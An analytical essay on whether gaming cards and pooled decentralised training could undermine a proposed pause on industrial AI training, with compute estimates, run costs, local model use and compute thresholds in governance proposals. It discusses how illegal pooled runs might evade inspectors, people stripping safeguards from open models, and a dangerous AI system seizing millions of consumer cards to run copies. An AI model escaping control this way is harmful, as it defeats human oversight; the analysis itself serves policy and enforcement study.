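During a complete pause, frontier training runs would stop growing. If pooled runs kept growing 20-fold a year, they would close a thousandfold gap in about 2.3 years (ln 1,000 ÷ ln 20), less than half the time it would take if the frontier kept growing. This is the critics' best quantitative argument, because the pause that Buterin proposes is about that long.

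The gap has probably widened since Epoch AI measured it. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, but laboratories now seldom publish such figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts the growth of frontier training compute at 5 times a year, which would bring the largest run to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by now. The same page lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could perform that much computation in about 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

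The starting point matters as well. Covenant-72B is the largest pooled run so far, but Pluralis-8B is a better guide to consumer hardware.

| Starting run | Frontier to match (FLOP) | Gap | Time at 20× a year | Time at 5× a year | Growth needed to catch up in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 | 2.3 years | 4.3 years | 32× a year |
| Covenant-72B | 5 × 10^27 | 10,000 | 3.1 years | 5.7 years | 100× a year |
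| Pluralis-8B | 5 × 10^26 | 16,000 | 3.2 years | 6.0 years | 130× a year |
| Pluralis-8B | 5 × 10^27 | 160,000 | 4.0 years | 7.4 years | 400× a year |

Even the most favourable row gives a time of more than two years, and it assumes growth that seems to have stopped. Growth of 20 times a year implies a pooled run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI had already given for 2025, and no later run has been larger.

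The runs that Pluralis organised are just as uneven. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, its model of September 2025 learned from 36.6 billion tokens, which implies about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Eight months later, Pluralis-8B used nearly twenty times as much compute. Pluralis-13B, in September 2026, trained on just 62.4 billion tokens and so used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a sixth of the compute for Pluralis-8B. Pluralis ran it to test a new architecture, not to set a record, so the fall is weak evidence of how large a run it could have organised. Still, a 20-fold yearly trend was easy to sustain when the first experiments were very small, and each further step now requires thousands more machines or much more money.

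Better algorithms could help a pooled run catch up sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, with a range of two to six. If that continued, a model begun two years into a pause would need a ninth of Grok 4's compute to match it, or about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Progress would probably slow, though, because researchers need a lot of computing power to find out which ideas work at large scale, and a pause would take most of it away.

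### How long a run is worth continuing

A slow pool can partly compensate by training for longer. In normal times this only makes sense up to a limit, because somebody who starts later with better equipment will finish first. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates that limit.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline T and has to decide on a starting time S. Starting later gives access to better chips, better algorithms and a larger budget, which together grow at a rate g. It also leaves less time to train. The useful compute by the deadline is therefore proportional to

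e^(gS) × (T − S)

Waiting a little longer raises the first factor by a proportion g and lowers the second by a proportion 1 ÷ (T − S). The two effects balance when the run lasts

T − S = 1 ÷ g = 1 ÷ (g_hardware + g_software + g_spending)

The rates in this formula are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, so something that triples every year has a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. Sevilla and colleagues used 0.28 for hardware, 0.54 for software and 1.03 for spending. These add up to 1.85, which makes the longest worthwhile run 0.54 years, or six and a half months.

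That version assumes developers cannot change their chips during a run. If they can, they have less reason to wait for a larger budget, since they can buy more chips as new money comes in. An analysis added to the article in May 2026 raises the limit to 10.2 months for that case. Epoch AI's simpler update leaves out spending and uses newer estimates of progress, 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x a year for hardware. The limit is then 1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.30) years, or 8.6 months.

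A pause removes most of the reasons to delay a training run. Volunteers already own their cards and can add faster ones to a run in progress, and spending on industrial chips has stopped. The remaining reason is that somebody may find a better algorithm after the run has begun, when a developer usually can't change the model's design. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the best length for a run would be 1 ÷ 1.10 years, or 11 months. If a shortage of computing slowed the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the best length would be two and a half years, longer than a two-year pause. Training through the whole pause becomes the best plan once algorithmic progress falls below about 1.65-fold a year.

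A pause would also remove the competition that limits how long training runs last. Sevilla and colleagues argue that laboratories whose runs are much too long or too short lose out to others, though they don't claim that every laboratory plans around a deadline. During a pause, no legal rival could overtake a pool that needed 18 months, so one and two years are both reasonable run lengths for judging what home computers could achieve. However, a long run would give investigators more time to find the people behind it.

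### From gaming cards to useful speed

The other way to estimate the size of a pooled run is to begin with the hardware and subtract what a pool would lose. The world's gaming cards have a raw stock of about 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and the useful speed of a pool is

raw stock × owners who join × hours available × share with enough memory × utilisation ÷ loss from distribution

Only some of these factors have been measured well, so the three cases below are assumptions chosen to be consistent with what past projects achieved.

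The low, middle and high cases assume that one owner in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100 joins, respectively. With 240 million cards in use, that means 24,000, 240,000 and 2.4 million cards. The cases also assume that the cards are available for a third of the day in the low case, half in the middle one and four-fifths in the high one.

The low case uses Pluralis's rule that a card must have at least 24 gigabytes of memory. Perhaps 2 per cent of gaming cards qualify, but they are nearly five times as fast as the average card, so they hold about 10 per cent of the total raw speed. In the middle case, better software lowers the minimum to 16 gigabytes, and perhaps a tenth of cards qualify, with 30 per cent of the speed. In the high case the minimum is 12 gigabytes, and about 40 per cent of cards qualify, with 60 per cent of the speed. None of the cases includes Pluralis's requirement of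 80 gigabytes of main memory.

Utilisation is the share of a card's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. The middle case uses 20 per cent, which Avraham and colleagues measured for cards in the stages of Pluralis-8B that were open to outsiders. The typical card there spent 0.28 seconds computing for every 0.14 seconds it waited for data. Fast cards on slow connections waited one and a half to nearly two times as long as they computed, so the low case uses 10 per cent. The high case uses 35 per cent, about what Pluralis's own well-connected machines reached.

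The amount of compute lost by distributing training depends on how many copies of the model train at once. If 100 cards share each copy, the low case has one or two copies, the middle case about 120 and the high case about 7,700. Under Epoch AI's rule of thumb, each eightfold increase in copies requires 1.5 times the compute, so the three cases need about 1.1, 2.5 and 6 times the compute of a run with a single copy. The estimate for the high case is the least certain because it is furthest from the eight copies that Charles and colleagues tested.

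| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw stock (FLOP/s) | 8.4 × 10^21 | 8.4 × 10^21 | 8.4 × 10^21 |
| Owners who join | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Hours available | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of speed on cards with enough memory | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Utilisation | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Loss from distribution | ÷ 1.1 | ÷ 2.5 | ÷ 6 |
| **Useful speed (FLOP/s)** | 2.5 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 2.4 × 10^18 |
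| **Training compute in one year (FLOP)** | 8 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 7.4 × 10^25 |
| **Training compute in two years (FLOP)** | 1.6 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

The low case is close to what the outside contributors to Pluralis-8B achieved in 2026. The middle case is a network about one and a half times as fast as Covenant-72B's, but built from gaming cards, which would be a remarkable achievement for an illegal project. Nobody has come near the high case.

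| Training compute | Time in the low case | Time in the middle case | Time in the high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 13 years | 4 months | 5 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 126 years | 3 years | 7 weeks |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,260 years | 31 years | 16 months |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 6,300 years | 160 years | 6.7 years |

In the middle case, a pool would pass 10^24 FLOP within months but would not reach 10^25 before a two-year pause ended. In the high case, it would pass 10^26 eight months before the pause ended. By the end, it would have used less than a third of Grok 4's training compute, or about 3 per cent of what a frontier run probably uses now. Better algorithms would help, but not enough to change the result. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the best strategy for a high-case pool would be to wait about 13 months and then train until the pause ended. That run would be equivalent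 to about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP with the algorithms available when the pause began.

On these estimates, gaming cards are unlikely to undermine a 99 per cent cut by training a large model together. Even in the high case, the pool does the work of about 5,900 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak. A 99 per cent cut in the autumn of 2026 would still have left room for 420,000 H100s.

The estimates may be too low. People who volunteer for an AI project probably own better cards than the average gamer, and if every volunteer in the middle case had enough memory, the useful speed would rise by up to three times. The raw stock could be almost twice as large as assumed, or only a third as large. The cases also leave out small servers. A thousand H100s that inspectors had missed, for example in a few university basements, would do 4 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s at 40 per cent utilisation if fast links connected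 them, four times as much as the 240,000 gamers in the middle case.

### Recruitment costs more than bandwidth

In the middle case, low participation reduces the raw stock by a factor of 1,000. All the other losses, of which slow connections are only one, together reduce it by a factor of about 80. Much of the debate about decentralised training concerns bandwidth, where better methods might increase a pool's effective compute by a factor of two or five. Getting one gamer in ten to join would increase it far more.

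Better engineering alone would not make up for low recruitment, because even if every card in the middle case had enough memory and ran at 40 per cent utilisation with no loss from distribution, the pool would perform only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. To reach 10^26 FLOP in a year with the middle case's technology, organisers would need to recruit about 7 per cent of all owners, or 17 million cards. To match Grok 4's training compute in two years, they would need between a fifth and a quarter of all owners. These shares account for the greater loss from distribution in a larger pool.

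Folding@home's peak speed equals that of about 70,000 average gaming cards running continuously, or 0.03 per cent of today's raw stock. The middle case assumes 0.05 per cent before the other losses, and the high case assumes 0.8 per cent, about 27 times Folding@home's record. The stock of cards was smaller in 2020, so Folding@home's share of it was somewhat larger than 0.03 per cent. But Folding@home was also legal, and newspapers were encouraging people to join, which probably helped it recruit.

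Pluralis-8B had more applicants than it could use. Avraham and colleagues found that requests kept coming throughout the run, and that those who got in had typically waited nearly six hours, with some waiting more than a week. But the middle case needs about 24,000 cards with enough memory, about 40 times the 612 internet addresses that applied. Pluralis also says its runs combine home computers with machines from major cloud providers and from marketplaces where small operators rent out GPUs. A pause would close the cloud providers, and probably many of the marketplaces.

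Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, would lose much less from being distributed, because most of the computers only need to run the model on problems and send back its attempts. Kryś and colleagues point out that this takes less memory than ordinary training and works over a normal internet connection. This would ease the memory limit in the table. However, utilisation would fall, because a card producing attempts spends much of its time reading the model from memory rather than doing arithmetic. The pool would still need as many volunteers, and it would also need a good model to start from.

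### Electricity and money

A computer with an RTX 4090 draws about 500 watts while training. Running it all year uses about 4,400 kilowatt-hours, which costs $660 at 15 cents each. A few enthusiasts would hardly notice, but it's a lot to ask of hundreds of thousands of people, especially where electricity costs twice as much.

Electricity is affordable for the pool as a whole. If all the cards were as efficient as the RTX 4090, electricity would cost about $5 million a year in the middle case, spread over many household bills. In the high case it would cost $160 million a year, or about $220 million to reach 10^26 FLOP. Cheaper and older cards do less work per watt and could double these figures. H100s in a data centre would need only about $15 million of electricity to reach 10^26 FLOP.

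At $50 an hour for an eight-chip B200 server, the computing for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost around $190 million, less than the electricity alone for the high-case pool. This is why nobody builds such a pool from gaming cards for commercial reasons today. During a pause nobody could rent the servers, so a pool might become the only method available, though someone would still have to pay for it.

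Donors have supported large open models before. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run using computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and will train on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Open Athena started the run by early September 2026 and expected pretraining to finish on 1 December. The middle-case pool would need about nine months for the same work. But this gift supported an ordinary centralised run, done legally and in public. A foundation that financed a banned run would be taking a serious legal risk, and it couldn't donate data-centre chips that have to stay off.

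Cryptocurrency is the obvious alternative, since it can pay anonymous strangers in many countries, but Covenant AI's experience shows that this becomes expensive. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, the price of the network's token and the cost of B200 chips left participants in its largest run with little room to optimise, and performance stopped improving compared with earlier, smaller runs. The company responded by redesigning the incentives. People with graphics cards at home have lower costs because they already own the hardware, but they do much less useful work per dollar of electricity. A pause could also reduce the payments if exchanges refused to trade a token meant to finance illegal training.

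Pluralis hopes that contributors will eventually share the income from the model they train. Each contributor holds only one part of it, so in principle nobody can copy the whole, and the network could charge people to use it. During a pause, customers would have to buy from an illegal seller, while older models remained free to download. The new model would have to be clearly better than those to earn much, which is difficult for a pool that takes two years to reach a fraction of the old frontier.

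The laboratories spend far more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A government that wanted to break the pause could afford such sums, but it would have little reason to pay gamers' electricity bills when it could run data-centre chips in secret.

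## What personal computers can do with models that already exist

A finished language model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that can be used without further training. Developers of open-weight models publish this file for anyone to download. An industrial pause would shut down the data centres that run closed models such as GPT-5, but downloaded copies of open-weight models would keep working on their owners' computers.

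### Why a finished model needs so little hardware

Training a model with 27 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule. Running the finished model takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, or a third of a second at the peak speed of an RTX 4090. In practice the card needs about 15 seconds, because it has to read the whole model from memory for every token it generates.

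Running a model also takes much less memory than training it. Training Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B would take about 430 gigabytes, at 16 bytes per parameter. Somebody who only wants to run it can keep only the parameters and compress them to about 4 bits each. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives the model's compressed size as 15 gigabytes, and estimates that compression typically lowers a model's score by 1 to 3 points on an index where this one scores 46. A card with 24 gigabytes can hold the compressed model with memory left over. If 2 per cent of gaming cards have that much memory, as assumed earlier, about 5 million people could run it.

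Fine-tuning uses the same calculations as pretraining but on far less text, often millions of tokens instead of trillions. It needs as much memory as pretraining if it changes every parameter. A popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, so only the added ones need the extra memory that training requires.

### How quickly frontier performance reaches one card

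In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card then costing under $2,500, matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74 per cent in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 per cent. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

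Figures from 2026 suggest a similar lag. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Google's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 on the company's overall index, eight months after GPT-5 came out. But the comparison used GPT-5's "low" setting, which limits how long it reasons, so the lag behind the frontier was longer. In August, a 27-billion-parameter model reached 52 on the index, according to Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, had scored 57. If the scale stayed the same between April and August, the best small model was more than six months behind.

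Small models also share a weakness in factual knowledge that an overall index can obscure. On a test of such knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Artificial Analysis gave Gemma 4 31B a score of −45 and Qwen3.5 27B a score of −42, against −10 for GPT-5. A small model has less room to store facts, and longer reasoning cannot make up for that. However, on tasks that require many steps of action, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55, against 46 for GPT-5 at its medium setting.

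Open models are closer to the frontier when their size is not limited. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Bogaart and colleagues report that it had widened slightly since October 2025. The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Public benchmarks probably understate the lag of models that fit on one card for the same reason.

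These lags apply only while the data centres are running. Alibaba and Google train their small models on industrial hardware, so a pause would stop them from releasing new ones. Home users would keep the models they had downloaded, but they would get no closer to the frontier unless somebody trained better ones. The middle-case pool of 240,000 gamers would need about a year to train a new 27-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, while a thousand H100s that inspectors had missed would need about three months.

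### Buterin's five years

Buterin expects a laptop to match today's supercomputers in about five years. That estimate is far too long for running models, since one gaming card catches up within about a year.

Five years from now, a laptop will probably still be unable to train a model as capable as Grok 4 in a year. A laptop with a peak speed of 2.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, running at 40 per cent of it, does about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP in a year. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 1.5 million times as much. If hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold, it will take about ten years before a laptop can train an equally capable model in a year. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, it will take about seven. Closing the gap in five years would require hardware and algorithms together to improve 17-fold a year.

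The laptop itself changes little during a two-year pause. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracked the best open model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run. The best model's score on an intelligence index rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026, though the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. The index has an arbitrary zero point, so these scores don't support the article's claim that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months. Nearly all of the improvement came from better models, which companies had trained in data centres.

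### Models too large for one card

Very large models are hard to fit on home computers, which helps the pause's other purpose, denying computing power to a dangerous system that already exists. According to Willison, DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, has 1.7 trillion parameters. Compressed to 4 bits each, they take up 850 gigabytes, which would require 36 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

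If those cards were in different homes, every token would have to pass through all 36 before the model could start on the next. At 50 milliseconds per step, each token would take 1.8 seconds, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would take five hours. The chain could work on many answers at once, so its total output might still be considerable, but the delay on each answer would be a serious handicap in a fast-moving fight. Even a system that took over all 5 million suitable cards could run only about 140,000 copies of the model at 36 cards each.

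This limit would not apply to a smaller model, or to a large one on an unregistered server. If a dangerous system fit on one graphics card, millions of copies could run, and an industrial pause would do little to stop them.

### Training on one gaming card

A home computer can also train models that do not fit in its graphics card's memory. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the parameters and all the running information in the computer's main memory, which is slower and cheaper. The program copies one layer at a time to the card, calculates with it and discards it, and it copies the next layer while the card is still working. On the way back through the model, the card sends each layer's gradients to main memory, where the ordinary processor updates the parameters.

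They tested this on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 gigabytes of memory. It trained a model with 14 billion parameters at 30 TFLOP/s (3 × 10^13 FLOP/s), about a fifth of the peak speed they list for the card, and processed 341 tokens per second. An established method that also uses main memory ran out of memory on the same machine. The computer needed 104 gigabytes of main memory. Few gaming PCs have that much, but an enthusiast can install it.

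To check that the method trains correctly, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on about 276,500 maths problems, using a data-centre chip. The model's accuracy rose from 37.6 to 92.5 per cent. The gain probably overstates how much mathematics it learned. Many of the dataset's problems were rewritten from a smaller set, and the researchers split the dataset at random into training and test problems, so the test very likely contained variants of training problems.

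The speed on the RTX 3090 suggests what one owner could do. The table assumes 300 tokens per maths problem. The smaller pretraining run uses 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of limited computing. The larger run uses 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for Qwen2.5, this model's family.

| Training job for a 14-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Time on one RTX 3090 |
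|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the maths problems, one pass | 83 million | 2.8 days |
| Larger fine-tune | 1 billion | 34 days |
| Small pretraining run | 280 billion | 26 years |
| Pretraining like Qwen2.5's | 18 trillion | 1,700 years |

A newer card might be several times faster, but it still could not finish the work in the last two rows within a two-year pause. One person could do the work in the first two rows without a network or helpers, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice. Leakage from personal computers would most likely consist of thousands of people adapting existing models to particular jobs or removing the safeguards that developers built in.

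### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems, is the form of further training best suited to pooling computers over the internet. The machines that generate the attempts do not need to communicate with one another. Each downloads the current model and sends back text, which is far smaller than gradients. A slow machine contributes fewer attempts but does not delay the others.

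Prime Intellect tried this in 2025. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe two weeks of experiments with QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba that was already good at reasoning. Outsiders' machines generated the attempts, and a central cluster owned the updates:

1. The cluster sent out the latest model through relay servers.
2. The outside machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 maths and programming problems.
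3. Checking machines confirmed that the contributors had used the right model and had not cut answers short to save effort.
4. The cluster made eight updates from the 4,096 answers, while the outside machines were already working on the next set.

The model took up 62 gigabytes and reached the machines in 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbit/s. A home connection of 200 Mbit/s would need 41 minutes. The cluster took about 22 minutes a round, so it would be nearly two rounds ahead by the time the download finished. This delay may not matter much, because in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model learned just as well when the attempts came from a version up to four rounds old.

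Generating attempts took 4.5 times as much computing as updating the model, so scattered machines could do about 82 per cent of the computing. Jaghouar and colleagues expect that share to rise as problems get harder, because a model then needs more attempts for each success.

The measured gains were small:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
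| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

A pair of AIME papers has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is worth less than one problem. Jaghouar and colleagues explain that QwQ-32B had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, and that stronger results would probably need a better starting model or better problems. The experiment is good evidence that the method works over the internet, but weak evidence that a pool could greatly improve a model.

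It was also less suited to homes than the design suggests. The uncompressed model needs at least three 24-gigabyte cards, and the checking system detects compressed copies, so the owner of a single card could not have used one instead. Some contributors had full servers of H100s. The central cluster, the relay servers and the program that assigned the work were obvious targets for a shutdown. During a pause, the organisers would need to replace the cluster with something like one hidden eight-chip server, which has enough memory to update a model of this size.

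### Would algorithms keep improving?

The more serious worry about small-scale work is that it could find better methods, which would reduce the computing that future models need. Epoch AI estimates from the results of frontier models that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same ability. Elsewhere it gives a range of two to six. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher rate for developers matching an ability that somebody else has already reached. One commenter points out that reasoning models complicate such figures, because they need less computing for training but more to answer.

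Individual models also show how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability can fall. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150 on an index of general ability in August 2025, with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training. Less than six months later, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as much. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of its compute, though the estimate for Grok 4 is speculative and the margins of error on both scores are wide. Comparing a pool's training compute with Grok 4's may therefore overstate how far behind the pool is. In two years, the middle-case pool would have enough compute to train a model like Kimi K2.5, which anyone can already download.

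People who expect research to continue can also argue that researchers can test ideas without fast connections between computers. At the speed of the RTX 3090 in the MegaTrain test, one card could train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens in about 46 days. A thousand owners could each test a different idea at the same time. DiLoCo, the method behind most pooled training, first worked on a model smaller than that, with 150 million parameters. Laboratory researchers left idle by the pause could also use capable open models to write their code.

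The opposing view is that algorithms improve quickly because laboratories have so much computing to test them with. The sixfold estimate comes from years when training compute was also growing about fivefold a year, so it cannot be used to predict how fast algorithms would improve if experiments had to stay small. Falling prices are no better as evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, but attributes this partly to cheaper hardware and economic forces.

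INTELLECT-2 provides some direct evidence that small experiments can mislead. The researchers taught models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to keep their reasoning to a requested length, but the 32-billion-parameter model learned this much more slowly and never did it reliably. Training also stayed stable in the small models, while both 32-billion-parameter models showed the warning signs that come before a collapse. A hobbyist with one graphics card would not have discovered either problem. Buterin makes the related argument that quality depends heavily on computing power, especially in the early versions of a new approach.

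Catching up is also easier than leading. A later developer knows that a result is possible, can often read how others achieved it, and can train on a stronger model's answers. A pause would switch off the strongest models, and nobody would release better ones to imitate. Fast catch-up progress is therefore good evidence that existing abilities will spread, but much weaker evidence that hobbyists could surpass the best models built before the pause.

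Nobody has measured how much a pause would slow algorithmic progress. The next table shows how the rate of progress affects what a pool could achieve by the end of a two-year pause, if it times its run as well as possible. The results are expressed in terms of the algorithms available at the start of the pause.

| Algorithmic progress | Middle-case pool (equivalent FLOP) | High-case pool (equivalent FLOP) |
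|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 6.4 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 3-fold a year | 9.6 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 6-fold a year | 2.4 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^26 |

Only the high-case pool with the fastest progress exceeds the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, and the largest training run today has probably used about ten times that.

Better algorithms would have a larger effect once the data centres came back on, because the laboratories could then apply the ideas developed during the pause to all their old hardware. In normal times, compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, which together make 15-fold progress. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year during a two-year pause, the laboratories would restart with a ninefold gain. That is about ten months of normal progress, so the pause would have delayed AI by about 14 months. If the improvement slowed to 1.5-fold a year,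 the delay would be about 20 months. Some of this research would go on even without gaming cards, since people can develop ideas on paper and test them on very small models.

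## Where proposed rules draw the line between industrial and personal hardware

Buterin exempts consumer hardware from his pause but gives no figure for where industrial hardware begins. Several other proposals set limits, ranging from eight data-centre chips to about 100,000. Even the lowest limit is far above what an ordinary gamer owns. The proposals differ much more in what they would require of universities and small companies.

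### The limits in H100s and gaming cards

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it, and it would last for decades if necessary. Unlike Buterin's pause, it would let data centres keep running existing models under inspection, because it mainly restricts training and research. It would ban training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or adding more than 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing one. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would not.

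To enforce this, governments would have to bring every "covered chip cluster" into a declared facility. The treaty covers any cluster with more combined speed or memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit the training limits. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

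Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would set the limit half as high. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose that nobody should own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They concede that "something would be lost", but think a limit that is too low would only hamper a few people's projects, while one that is too high could kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, so the two lowest limits come from people with much the same view of the danger.

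Other proposals set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify limits. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licenses for clusters above 10^17 FLOP/s, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require them above 10^18 FLOP/s.

The United States briefly had a much higher threshold, which applied only to reporting. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required owners to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that was in a single data centre, had connections of more than 100 Gbit/s and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. The order did not restrict how owners used these clusters.

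The table expresses each limit in terms of two current gaming cards. According to Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090, its fastest gaming card, reaches about 2.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and has 32 gigabytes of memory. The mid-range RTX 5060 reaches about 3.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s and has 8 gigabytes.

| Proposal | Limit | H100s | RTX 5090s | RTX 5060s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 8 H100s | 8 | 38 | 210 |
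| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB | 16 | 76 by speed, 40 by memory | 410 by speed, 160 by memory |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 480 | 2,600 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 4,800 | 26,000 |
| US order of 2023 | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 | 480,000 | 2.6 million |

These conversions depend on which operations one counts. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count 8-bit operations and estimate that 100 high-end gaming cards equal 33 H100s, about twice as many as a 16-bit count gives. Counting 8-bit operations lowers the treaty's speed limit from 76 RTX 5090s to 38. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent in two ways that agree for an H100 but can differ by a factor of two for a gaming card, so a final text would need to specify which one applies.

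### The case for leaving small-scale computing out

Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. They note that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) also excludes small-scale use.

One reason to leave out small-scale computing is privacy. To be sure how people use a few dozen AI chips, an authority would also have to be sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 gaming cards, which would mean looking into people's homes. Another reason is that inspectors usually rely on samples and estimates, in which a small violation is hard to tell from statistical noise. Baker and colleagues suggest that leaving small-scale computing out could be an advantage, since it limits government overreach.

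The researchers acknowledge that the exclusion has a drawback, since a frontier model may be dangerous even when someone runs it on a small scale. Some specialised models also need little computing. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*, an article about the 2024 proposals, gives the example of protein-folding models that could help someone make a pathogen, and quotes the researchers' conclusion that such models "will require other policy approaches". The risk from these models is a good reason to control dangerous biological materials, but a weak reason to register gaming cards, because a model that needs so little computing could run on almost any computer.

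### What three owners would have to do

The next table applies the rules to a gamer with one RTX 5090, a university laboratory with 24 H100s in three servers, and a small company with a single eight-H100 server.

| Proposal | Gamer | University laboratory | Small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Nothing | Register the chips and admit inspectors; get approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP | Keep the server unregistered; get approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP |
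| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nothing | Accept monitoring | Nothing until it buys a ninth H100 |
| Sastry and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing, as a small-scale user | Nothing, as a small-scale user |
| US order of 2023 | Nothing | Report only very large training runs | Report only very large training runs |

In the entries for Yudkowsky and Soares, we assume that their limit for individuals would also apply to organisations. Under the US order, "very large" meant more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The laboratory's 24 H100s could reach the biological limit in about four months, so a biology department might have had to report a run even though its cluster was thousands of times smaller than the threshold for reporting clusters.

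Under the draft treaty, the laboratory would have to give its government the location, type and serial number of every chip within 120 days, and an updated list every 90 days. It would have to give two weeks' notice and get approval before moving a chip, and dispose of broken chips under supervision. At 40 per cent of peak speed, its chips would reach the limit of 10^22 FLOP in 12 days. For any run above that limit, it would have to disclose all its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The small company would reach the same limit in about five weeks.

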